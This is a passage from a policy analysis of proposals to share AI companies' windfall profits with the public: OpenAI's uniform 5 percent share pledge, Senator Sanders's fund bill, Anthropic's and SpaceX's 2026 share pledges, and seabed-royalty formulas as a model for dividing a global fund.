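A clause requiring all five signatures therefore works only if the firms cannot easily drop it later. They could make renegotiation slow, for instance by requiring a new shareholder vote at each company. Even then, the last firm to sign can demand something in return. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew its support, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004, the European Union agreed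 to back Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the treaty later that year. If a pledge required signatures from firms holding a large share of the industry's total value, Google's parent company, Alphabet, would probably be in Russia's position.

### One rate for everyone

OpenAI's plan asks every company for the same 5 percent, and climate economists have supported this kind of uniform promise. In *Price Carbon* (2015), David MacKay, Peter Cramton and colleagues argue that letting each country choose its own target encourages weak targets. They propose that countries negotiate a single carbon price that each will adopt if the others do.

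In the five-firm example, every dollar given returns 40 cents to each firm. If the firms choose their own rates, each chooses zero, because it pays a dollar to get 40 cents back. If instead each firm names a rate and all of them must give the lowest rate named, raising the common rate costs each firm one dollar for every two it gets back, so each should name the full 5 percent. A single number also makes it easy to see which firm is holding the others back.

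This works less well when firms benefit unequally. OpenAI and Anthropic are almost entirely AI companies, but 5 percent of Alphabet or Meta includes a large advertising business, and 5 percent of SpaceX includes rockets and satellites. If Google expected only 15 cents of benefit from each dollar given, five gifts would return 75 cents for every dollar it paid, so it would name a rate of zero and nobody would give anything. The firms could apply the rate only to their AI businesses, but they would have to agree on what counts as AI. Anthropic might also want credit for the 5 percent it has since promised to its own fund.

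### Paying the firms that sign

A firm that expects its rivals to refuse may not bother to sign even a conditional pledge. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). Under an ordinary assurance contract, signers pay nothing if too few people sign. In Tabarrok's version, a sponsor also pays them a bonus in that case.

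Suppose a foundation promises $1 billion to any of the five firms that signs, to be paid only if at least one other firm refuses. OpenAI should then sign if it expects a refusal, because it would collect the $1 billion, and it should also sign if it expects the other four to sign, because it would gain $50 billion. Signing is also better in both cases for Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, so all five sign and the foundation pays nothing.

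The foundation must still be able to pay up to $4 billion, or nobody will believe the offer. It must also require all five firms to sign. If three signatures were enough, a firm that expected three others to sign would gain more by staying out.

The bonus helps only when firms distrust each other. If Google gets 15 cents from each dollar given, a completed pledge costs it $12.5 billion overall, so it would refuse if it expected the others to sign. The foundation would then pay $4 billion to four of the world's richest companies and get no pledge. Before offering a bonus, a sponsor would need to know whether the rivals stayed silent in July because they doubted each other or because they disliked the plan.

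### Foreign and open-weight developers

Each extra signature a pledge requires makes it more likely to fail. If each of the five American firms independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 33 percent. If only four of the five must agree, the chance rises to 74 percent. If the pledge needs all five and also three foreign developers, each with a 20 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all eight sign is below 0.3 percent. Chinese companies in particular have little reason to give shares to a fund run by the US government, or to pay into a fund that benefits only Americans.

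Leaving foreign companies out would do less damage under this proposal than under the Windfall Clause. A profit pledge lowers the return on each new investment, whereas the cost of a one-time gift of ordinary shares falls on the people who own the company that day. Later investors pay less for each share and can expect the same return as before. The firm loses the chance to sell the donated shares to pay for computing power, and employees' existing shares lose 5 percent of their value. These costs are modest, so OpenAI could probably afford to give 5 percent even if its rivals did not.

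Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can run them. Many earn little from the models, so a threshold based on revenue would miss them. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would include more of them, but 5 percent of their shares might be worth very little. Their free models would still affect the fund, because they push down the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic can charge and so reduce the value of the fund's shares. Meta, one of the five firms, has released open-weight models, so a rule that exempted such developers could let it avoid giving shares.

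A more practical threshold would require firms that together earn, say, 80 percent of American AI revenue to join. New companies would then count as they grew, and no small developer could block the pledge.

### Whether rivals may agree on a pledge

American competition law bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to give away shares does not fix prices or divide up customers, so a court would probably weigh its effects instead of condemning it automatically. A charitable purpose would not exempt it. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court held that competition law applied to an agreement on student financial aid between the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But it told the lower court to give more weight to the universities' social aims.

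The firms would have to be careful how they defended the pledge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Courts could likewise reject a claim that a joint pledge makes the AI race safer by giving firms less reason to compete.

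Side agreements are probably a greater danger than the gift itself. Executives meeting to discuss the gift might share their fundraising or hiring plans. If the signatories agreed to deny chips or cloud services to a firm that refused to give, they could face an illegal boycott case. Any penalty for refusing should therefore come from customers, employees or officials acting independently.

Encouragement from the White House would not protect the firms from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices. The firms could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it intended to challenge the pledge, but its answer would not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing.

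It would be safer for the five firms to ask Congress for a law that takes 5 percent from each of them. They could do this openly. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected joint lobbying from competition law, even when the companies want a law that helps them against competitors. A law would also solve the problem of trust, since no firm would have to give before all of them were bound.

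### Senator Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill on June 18, 2026 that would compel large AI companies to give ten times as much as OpenAI proposed. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a 50 percent tax on these companies, payable in new shares. Each company would issue as many shares as already existed and give them to a public fund, halving each current owner's stake.

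Sanders's tax would also apply to shares issued later, although he calls it a one-time tax. For every share a company sold to investors or gave to employees, it would have to give another to the fund. This would protect the public from the dilution that has reduced the OpenAI Foundation's stake, but it would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company worth $900 billion raises $100 billion after paying the tax. The new investors would get 10 percent of the shares and the fund would get another 10 percent, so the value of the earlier private owners' holdings would fall from $450 billion to $400 billion.

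The bill would remove the reason to wait for rivals, because every covered company would have to give up shares. A company that paid too little would owe enough shares to give the fund 60 percent instead of 50. The bill would also prevent companies from using share buybacks to reduce what they owe.

Senator Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that his proposed fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations. Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would provide more than $1,000 per person annually. If the fund instead held a 5 percent stake in the companies it covers, the same payout rate would provide only about $100 per person.

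The source of the cash is unclear. A 5 percent payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay total dividends of about $700 billion a year, more than four times Apple's recent annual profit. Young, unprofitable AI companies could contribute nothing for now.

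The bill would also give the government much more control than OpenAI's plan. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and appoint directors, who could put public safety and workers' welfare ahead of profit. Commissioners would have to restrain the companies even though the public's yearly payments would depend on the companies' market value. The bill forbids commissioners to use their votes to coordinate competitors, which would be a real temptation because the fund would hold half of every major firm.

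In *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, Mollenkamp (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law under Republican control. Democrats will control Congress in 2027, but Trump could still veto it, and it is unclear how many Democrats would support taking half of the AI companies.

Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill addresses this by treating a foreign company that takes over an American one as American if the American company's former shareholders own more than half of the foreign company. A company that still has its managers and much of its business in the United States would also usually count as American. The US would find it much harder to make a developer that had always been based in Beijing or Paris issue shares to the Treasury.

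Even within the United States, companies would have good reason to dispute whether the tax applied to them. It covers any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The revenue threshold is low enough to include many firms that will never earn a windfall. The definition of robotics could cover a maker of self-driving tractors. A cloud company that sold access to someone else's open-weight model might owe half its AI business, because the bill covers companies that distribute models as well as those that develop them.

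Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations, and only the AI part would pay the tax. Alphabet and Meta would want to assign as much value as possible to their untaxed businesses. Alphabet, for example, could spend years arguing about whether a search engine that uses an AI model to write its answers is an AI business.

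## The share pledges by Anthropic and SpaceX in October 2026

No one had yet taken up OpenAI's proposal in October 2026, when Anthropic and SpaceX's Elon Musk each promised to give away shares regardless of what rivals did. On October 18 Anthropic committed 5 percent of its stock to a new fund, and the next day Musk promised one SpaceX share to every child in the United States.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

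Anthropic said it would give 5 percent of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic says this structure "increases the stake as the company grows", but Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the increases are discretionary.

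The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. It could make large grants to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Unlike a private foundation, an LLC does not have to pay out at least 5 percent of its endowment each year, and it has to disclose less, according to experts quoted in an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News. But Anthropic gets no tax deduction until the shares move to a public charity.

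Because Anthropic owns the fund, it has set the shares aside but has not yet given them away. Anthropic's other shareholders lose nothing until the fund sells shares, donates them or spends money. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more an intention to do things later than "an act now".

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an initial public offering (IPO) at $83 each. The fund has since received nearly 850 million shares, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This implies that stockholders gave their approval. At about $95 each, those shares were worth about $80 billion, more than four times the combined value of the gifts that SpaceX and Musk have promised.

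### How large the stake could become

The baseline, which Anthropic had not disclosed in October, is the IPO price of $83. The board can first add shares when the price reaches about $124.50. Later thresholds depend on how Anthropic counts the steps. The second is $186.75 if each step is 50 percent above the previous one, or $166 if each step is half of the IPO price.

| Share price, as a multiple of $83 | Fund's stake if steps compound | Fund's stake if steps are fixed |
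|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times ($124.50) | 7 percent | 7 percent |
| 2 times ($166) | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| 4 times ($332) | 11 percent | 17 percent |
| 8 times ($664) | 15 percent | 33 percent |

An eightfold rise contains five steps if each 50% increase compounds on the last, or fourteen if each is a fixed 50% of the baseline. The wording "for every 50% increase" above a baseline slightly favours fixed steps but is still ambiguous, and the first threshold doesn't resolve the ambiguity because it is the same either way. The published terms also state no ceiling on the stake.

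Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion at the IPO price, counting shares it has yet to issue to staff and others. If the company grew to eight times that value, the fund would hold $1.8 trillion with compounding steps and about $4 trillion with fixed ones. It would have received about 16 or 37 percent of the growth, roughly comparable to the 20 and 50 percent rates in the top brackets of the Windfall Clause. If Anthropic issued no other shares, the other owners' holdings would still grow about 7.2-fold or 5.6-fold, instead of eightfold.

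O'Keefe and colleagues designed their brackets to avoid sudden jumps in what a firm owes, but each of Anthropic's steps is a jump of 2 percent of the company. These jumps are probably harmless, because managers can't hold down a traded share price as easily as accountants can move profit between years. The board's discretion matters much more, because a board under pressure from investors could let every threshold pass without adding a share and still keep to the announced terms.

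### What makes up the 20 percent

Anthropic says that roughly 20 percent of its shares will go to public purposes. Most of that comes from older promises by its founders and employees. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the seven co-founders would donate 80 percent of their wealth. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which come to about 1.7 billion shares. Employees have also pledged shares, which Anthropic matches three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before September 30.

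The table below assumes a total of about 17 billion shares, since 850 million is 5 percent of that. The employees' row converts TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion into shares at $95 each.

| Source | Shares | Part of the company | Who gives them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | 5.0 percent | All shareholders |
| Founders' 80 percent | 1,360 million | 8.0 percent | The seven founders |
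| Employees' pledges | about 240 million | 1.4 percent | The employees |
| Company's matching shares | 550 million | 3.2 percent | All shareholders |
| Total | about 3,000 million | 17.6 percent | |

This is close to Anthropic's figure. The remaining gap of about two percentage points may reflect the new shares sold in the IPO, which reduced every shareholder's percentage, or donations that the table leaves out.

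So the October announcement added about a quarter of the total. The founders' pledge is the largest part, and it depends on seven people keeping a personal promise. The employees choose their own causes, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of their money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of it may first sit in funds that pay out when the donor recommends. Those may be excellent uses, but they are very different from Bostrom's equal shares for all of humanity. Only the fund's 5 percent is described as money that might reach people directly.

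### Who controls the fund

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "playing games" by courting public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. He is right about control as far as ownership goes, because Anthropic owns the fund. Its board therefore has the final say over the fund, and also decides whether the stake grows.

However, the people who stand to gain most from Anthropic's share price do not choose most of that board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The founders hold 50.1 percent of that general vote through a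 single special share.

This gives Anthropic some protection against a board that would rather keep the money for investors. The public has no say, because the existing trustees appoint new ones, and ordinary shareholders have little. Michael Hiltzik complained in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that shareholders must trust the founders to do the right thing. Anthropic declined to answer him, citing rules that limit what a company may say before an IPO.

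Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was friendlier. He welcomed the commitment but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed that business skill would make them good at giving. He recommended supporting existing effective charities and said the plan was too abstract to get excited about. In October Anthropic promised to publish details of the fund's governance within months, along with a report on its progress towards its mission. The baseline is now public, but rules on who picks the recipients and how fast the money must go out would do more to address Buchanan's and Marcus's concerns, particularly if the board could not change those rules alone.

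### One SpaceX share, then two

On X, the social network he owns, Musk replied to Anthropic's announcement by recommending that the company give the shares directly to the public, and said he would do this himself. The next day he promised "one of my SpaceX shares to every kid in America" in 2027, which he called "the first of many".

The United States has about 73 million children, so the gift of one share to each was worth close to $11 billion at that day's closing price of $147.96, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public*. SpaceX's valuation of $1.77 trillion at $135 a share implies about 13.1 billion shares, so the gift was roughly 0.6 percent of the company. The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026) puts Musk's own stake at 38 percent, so he would give up about one in 70 of his shares.

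The promise doubled on November 25, when SpaceX said it would contribute one newly issued share to every "currently active" Trump Account and Musk would match the number. Trump Accounts are tax-advantaged investment accounts the federal government created for children. At SpaceX's share price of $127.44, two shares for every child would be worth $18.6 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says he will give two SpaceX shares* (2026), or about $255 per child.

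Half of the gift comes from Musk's own holding and costs other shareholders nothing. The other half consists of new shares issued by SpaceX, which dilute all shareholders. If SpaceX issued 73 million new shares, the cost would be about $9.3 billion, of which investors other than Musk would bear about $5.8 billion.

The number of children who will benefit is uncertain. The Treasury said it had set up about 70 million accounts, but a parent must claim an account before managing it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* notes that SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts are "active". If only 10 million accounts qualified, SpaceX's gift and Musk's matching gift would total about $2.5 billion. Musk could still give shares to the remaining children some other way, as his original promise would require, but he has not explained how.

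Children also could not use the money soon. Under Treasury rules, an account must generally hold donated shares for five years or until the child's growth period ends, whichever comes first, according to Outlook India's *‘Every Child In America’*. Critics argue that the accounts favour families who can afford to add their own savings. An equal gift to each child would be fairer, but it would not help a 50-year-old who loses a job to AI, or anyone outside the United States. Anthropic's fund could in principle help both.

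Neither plan raises the problem David Sacks saw in government ownership of AI companies, because Anthropic keeps the fund's shares and the children would own SpaceX's. Marcus's objection about control also doesn't apply to Musk's version, because Musk cannot decide later how the children spend the proceeds.

### Who could enforce the promises

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act for the public if the OpenAI Foundation misuses its stake, because the Foundation is a charity. Anthropic's fund is part of a business, so the attorneys general would probably have much less power over it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law lets its shareholders sue if the directors fail to balance profit against its public purpose. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough to sue. But those shareholders usually gain if the fund keeps its shares, and the people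 the fund is meant to help have no right to sue. The trust is the most plausible enforcer because it can replace four directors.

It is unclear whether anyone could compel the founders to give away the 80 percent they pledged. The employees' pledges look somewhat firmer because Anthropic has reserved shares to match them, though the final amount depends on whether the employees give.

Musk's promise is even weaker legally. American courts generally do not enforce a promise to make a gift unless the recipient gave something in return or reasonably relied on it, and a child who has only heard about a post on X has done neither. SpaceX describes its part as a forward-looking commitment subject to risks, including government decisions. The Treasury must sign an agreement that fixes which children qualify and on what date, and that signed agreement would be far better evidence of a commitment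 than the posts.

The SpaceX promises have the advantage of early deadlines, so anyone will be able to see whether the shares arrive. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account* reports that the company's shares are due in December 2026 and Musk's after mid-June 2027, when a post-IPO ban on selling his shares expires. Anthropic's fund has no comparable deadline for spending.

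### Why neither waited for rivals

Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it made its IPO filing public. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that this helped investors "know what they're buying". As with any one-time gift of shares, most of the cost fell on the existing owners. Many of them were founders and employees who had already promised to give much of their stock away, so the decision was easier for Anthropic than it would be for most companies.

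The IPO was the first large test of Larks's objection that investors will prefer firms without a pledge. Orders came to nearly seven times the shares available, and Anthropic sold them at $83 each after marketing a range of $70 to $78. The pledge did not stop the company from raising money, but it may have lowered the price. If investors treated the 5 percent as gone, they would have paid about $87 without the fund, and that $4 difference is too small to detect because the price moved by more than that during the sale. The IPO is also weak evidence of how investors would react to a pledge of half of all profits.

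Some of the cost fell on Google, a rival that owned 13.4 percent of Anthropic after the offering, in shares without a general vote. The fund was worth $70 billion at the IPO price, so if it eventually gives everything away, Google bears about $9 billion of the cost.

SpaceX had already listed in June, so an approaching IPO cannot explain Musk's promise. Public anger could have influenced both pledges. In a Pew survey that June, 71 percent of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Makes Wild Promise to Every Kid in America* cites a September poll in which most Americans supported pausing AI development. The congressional elections were also weeks away. But companies that pledged nothing would also benefit from a calmer public, so anger alone does not explain why anyone went first.

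Rivalry for reputation explains the timing better. Musk made his promise a day after Anthropic's and presented it as the superior method, then doubled it within a week of Anthropic's record IPO. Another explanation is that he was joining other donors to Trump Accounts. Michael and Susan Dell had promised $6.25 billion in 2025, and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had pledged more than two million of her own shares in July. Both explanations are probably true, because it is hard to explain his direct reply to Anthropic without the rivalry, or his choice of Trump Accounts without the earlier donors.

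If reputation was the reward, these firms were not in the prisoner's dilemma described in the first section, at least for gifts of this size. Going first brought attention that a later signatory would have had to share. Competing for reputation requires no contract between rivals and raises no obvious antitrust problem. But it rewards announcements, and the public cannot easily compare 5 percent of a company held in a subsidiary with two shares in a child's account, so donors have little reason to make their promises enforceable.

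The contest has also attracted few firms. As of early December 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI do not appear to have matched either pledge. OpenAI can point out that its Foundation already holds a much larger stake, and it does not plan to list before 2027, so it may want the publicity later. Google and Meta have large businesses outside AI and no IPO ahead of them. Pledging 5 percent of either company would be expensive, and a third pledge would probably attract less attention than the first two.

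## Dividing a global fund: seabed mining royalties as a precedent

Most of the American plans of 2026 would benefit only Americans. OpenAI's proposed fund and Senator Sanders's bill would pay American citizens, and the shares that Musk and SpaceX promised would go to American children. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause to benefit people everywhere. Sharing a fund worldwide makes each person's portion much smaller. OpenAI's 5 percent stake comes to about $125 for each American or $5 for each person on Earth. The yearly payout from Sanders's fund would fall from more than $1,000 a person to about $43 if it were shared worldwide.

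### Whether to pay Americans or everyone

The case for a national fund is mostly practical. Congress can tax American companies or take shares in them, and its members answer to American voters, many of whom fear losing work to AI. The government also knows who its citizens are and how to pay them. Supporters can add that American taxpayers funded much of the early research, and that the companies depend on American courts, universities and power grids.

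Bostrom gave the main argument for a global fund in *Superintelligence*. If a company builds a machine that might escape human control, people in Lagos and Lima face the danger along with people in San Francisco, and nobody asked for their consent. He thought it only fair that everyone who shares the risk should share the gains. We expect a factory to compensate people downstream for similar reasons, even if they live across a border. But the argument has little force for someone who thinks AI is no more dangerous than other software, and $5 is poor compensation if catastrophe is a real risk.

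There is also an economic argument for a global fund, which holds even if AI is perfectly safe. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could stop poor countries from escaping poverty by selling goods made with cheap labour, as many countries have done. Poor countries could suffer even if they use little AI, because newly unemployed workers in rich countries would buy fewer of their exports. A fund that paid only Americans would not compensate a Vietnamese factory worker for that loss.

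An extra dollar also does more good in poor countries. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar to a person is inversely proportional to their income. On that assumption, $100 is worth 50 times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $50,000.

Both kinds of fund could exist at once, with taxes paying for the national one and voluntary pledges for the global one.

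### Three designs for a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three bodies that could receive the money. One is the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, which the company would pay automatically. Its managers, experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, would give grants to the projects they expected to improve human welfare most. No individual would have a right to any of the money.

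These managers would control enormous sums, so the sketch includes protections against bribery and political pressure. Managers would come from different countries and could not approve grants that mainly benefit their own. A majority might have to approve each grant, some votes could be anonymous, and no country could receive more than a set amount. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that people in richer countries may object, because the most effective projects are mostly in the poorest ones. They suggest guaranteeing some money to every country, possibly in proportion to its population. So even an expert-run fund may need an apportionment rule, a formula for how much each country or person receives.

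The Windfall Trust follows Bostrom's idea of equal shares. The company would pay a trust, and every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary. Trustees would decide how much to pay out now and how much to invest. They could also use the trust's money to buy the company, which would return part of the pledge to its investors. O'Keefe and colleagues think this could make the trust more appealing to firms than the other designs, but it would also tempt trustees friendly to the company to overpay. The company could guard against a government seizing the money by paying several trusts in different countries, and it could cut off any that became corrupt.

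Beneficiaries could sue trustees who misused the money, but few would go to court over a $60 share. For the expert-run fund, O'Keefe and colleagues borrow an idea from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne that would help here too. The charter would give an outside party, called a contract plaintiff, the right to monitor the managers and sue them.

The AI for Good Fund would use AI to advance the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are global targets on matters such as poverty and health. An oversight body would divide the money among teams, called "pods", for health, the environment and infrastructure, and close those that performed badly. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives might sit on its board. The pods could hire researchers, collect data and buy computing power, and a pod for unemployment might pay people to study or do community work.

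A signatory could also pay part of what it owes in AI services if a pod asked for them. This would need a strict pricing rule, because a firm could value its services at full retail price even though they cost very little to supply.

A very large windfall would strengthen the case for the trust. Rich governments gave a little over $200 billion in official aid in 2024, so a fund with $500 billion a year might run out of good projects. The trust's cash payments could absorb that much, but they would not pay for things that individuals rarely buy, such as research on new vaccines.

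An organisation also called the Windfall Trust has been trying to create legal entities that could receive this money. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, which introduces a recorded talk by Anna Yelizarova, describes assets owned by all of humanity and a basic income that would reach the poorest people first, with the income floor then rising steadily. Everyone would be an owner, but a German pensioner might wait decades for a payment. According to the same source, the legal forms under study included a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Singapore company and a waqf, which is a perpetual Islamic endowment. The organisers argue that the structure would be useful even without a windfall, because it could distribute a global basic income funded another way.

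Other proposals for international benefit sharing would give poorer countries computing power or access to AI systems instead of money. This could help them build their own industries, but families can't buy food with it, and the supplier can often cut it off.

### Five ways to divide $500 billion

Suppose a distributor has $500 billion, about what a firm would owe for one year in the Windfall Clause's example. It could divide the money equally among the 193 UN member states, giving each about $2.6 billion. That is about $260,000 for each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people and less than $2 for each Indian. This rule needs almost no data and matches how countries vote in the UN General Assembly. But it rewards countries for being small. India and China have more than a third of the world's people and would get 1 percent of the money. Separatist movements would gain a financial argument, and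 diplomats would have to decide whether Taiwan and Kosovo counted as states.

Equal shares per person would give everyone about $61. This is the easiest rule to defend in principle, and populous countries would like it. Small states might object, since Tuvalu would get only about $610,000 in total. People who see no reason to send money to millionaires would also object. The distributor would need reliable population figures, which many poor countries lack, and governments that received the money for their people would have a reason to overstate their populations. Paying people directly would avoid that problem but require a way to identify and reach each person. If this cost $6 a person, it would use about a tenth of the fund.

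A distributor could instead pay only the poorest. The World Bank counts roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day after adjusting for local prices, so each could receive about $620, more than half a year's income at that line. This probably does the most good per dollar. However, people just above the line would get nothing, and the countries where most of the company's customers live would get very little. The rule also depends on household surveys, which are infrequent and least reliable in war zones. Average national income is easier to measure, but a rule based on it would count a rich landowner in a poor country as poor.

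Weighting by jobs lost to AI would direct money to the people AI had harmed. If AI had displaced 50 million workers, each could get $10,000. Those workers would first have to agree on what counts as fair compensation. If payments matched lost wages, a Swiss insurance clerk might get 15 times as much as a call-centre worker in Manila, who probably needs the money more.

The data would be harder still to collect. Employers may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or hide its role, and governments would gain by reporting more losses. The figures would also leave out much of the harm that O'Keefe and colleagues fear in poor countries. Jobs at a factory that was never built would not be counted as lost, and an exporter who loses foreign customers may not know that AI was the cause.

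In August 2021, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) created reserve assets worth $650 billion and divided them among its members by a rule that favours large economies. Governments can exchange these assets, called special drawing rights, for currencies such as the dollar. Each member's share depended on its IMF quota, which is based mainly on the size of its economy. The United States has about 17 percent of the quotas, while all the low-income countries together received about 3 percent of the new assets. Poor countries could reasonably object that this rule gives more to countries that are already rich. Rich countries later promised to pass on about $100 billion to poorer ones, mostly as loans.

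The great advantage of the IMF's rule was that its members had already agreed on the quotas. Members received the assets three weeks after the final vote. The table applies the IMF's quotas and the two equal-share rules to the invented fund.

| Rule | Per person in India | Per person in Tuvalu | Per person in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per state | under $2 | about $260,000 | about $8 |
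| Equal shares per person | about $61 | about $61 | about $61 |
| IMF quotas | about $9 | about $260 | about $260 |

### Minerals that belong to everyone

States have tried before to write a rule for dividing a global resource. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, makes the minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the "common heritage of mankind". No country can claim the deposits. A company that wants to mine them under the convention needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which represents the member states, and must pay it royalties. Most interest is in nodules, lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico.

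Article 140 of the convention requires the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to share the financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing states and to peoples who do not yet govern themselves, but it gives no formula. The ISA's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) finds two reasons for sharing in the article, which lead to different rules. If humanity owns the minerals jointly, everyone has a similar claim, but if the aim is to redistribute income, poor countries should get more. A windfall from AI would belong to a company's shareholders, so a firm that pledged part of it could choose either approach.

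The ISA would use royalties first to cover its own running costs, then to compensate developing countries whose mineral exports lose value because of seabed mining. Countries would share only what remained. Member states currently pay the running costs through dues, and rich countries pay the most, so the first royalties would mainly save rich countries money, though not much. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) recommends a budget of $30.7 million for 2027 and 2028 together.

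### The formulas and an odd result

The ISA has studied three formulas, all of which start from population and income. Let *P* be a country's share of the total population of the member states, *g* its income per person, and *G* the average of all the members' incomes per person. Each country gets a weight

*w* = (*G*/*g*)^*η*.

*η* (eta) sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries. If *η* is 1, a country with half the average income has a weight of 2. This matches the assumption that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income.

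The original formula multiplies weight by population, and the geometric mean formula takes the square root of the result:

original share = *wP* ÷ (sum of *wP* over all countries)

geometric mean share = √(*wP*) ÷ (sum of √(*wP*) over all countries).

The remaining version puts a floor and a ceiling on the original shares. The ISA gives these results for the 167 states that were then members, with *η* set to 1.

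| Country | Share of population | Income per person | Original formula | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 5.90% | 3.34% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1.25% | $500 | about 6.5% | 3.50% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01% | $5,475 | under 0.001% | 0.0125% |
| Palau | under 0.01% | $17,418 | under 0.001% | 0.0088% |

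The ISA's figure of 0.10 percent for Congo under the original formula is almost certainly a misprint, since Congo's population and income give about 6.5 percent.

Taking the square root reduces the influence of both income and population, which has a strange effect on individuals. Dividing a country's geometric mean share by its population leaves a payment per person proportional to

1/√(*P* × *g*).

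Under the geometric mean, the payment per citizen depends only on the size of a country's economy (population times income per person), and smaller economies get more per person. People in a small rich country can therefore receive far more than people in a large poor one. If a distributor divided the $500 billion this way, Palau would get about $2,400 per person and India about $25, although Palau's income per person is nine times India's. A small country could also raise its total by about 41 percent by splitting into two equal halves.

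The ISA nonetheless found that the geometric mean produced the least inequality and the most welfare of the three formulas. Its comparison measures inequality between countries' shares, so giving Tuvalu as much as India would count as perfectly equal. A fund for people rather than countries should use the original formula, which would pay about $96 per person in India and $11 in Palau. Its drawback is political, because Palau's government would receive only about $200,000 out of $500 billion. A minimum payment per country would fix that at little cost to the others.

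The original formula is also sensitive to bad data. If Somalia's true income per person were twice the reported $107, its share would fall by almost half. Raising *η* from 1 to 2 would make the formula even more sensitive, and Somalia, with about 1 percent of India's population, would get more than three times India's share. The ISA found that this change would leave more countries worse off than better off, so it would be hard to pass where each country has a vote.

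### What countries could expect to receive

No company mines the deep seabed commercially yet, so all payment figures are projections. Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, suppose that three nodule mines open in 2028 and three more in 2031. Each mine pays a royalty of 2 percent of the metals' value for about five years and 6 percent after that. They subtract $13 million a year for the ISA's running costs and a quarter of the royalties for compensation. They divide the rest using a newer formula, from a 2025 report to the Finance Committee, that also accounts for countries' vulnerability. All amounts are in 2018 dollars.

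| Yearly amounts | 2028–2030 | 2031–2035 | 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of metals | $5,550 million | $12,600 million | $16,050 million |
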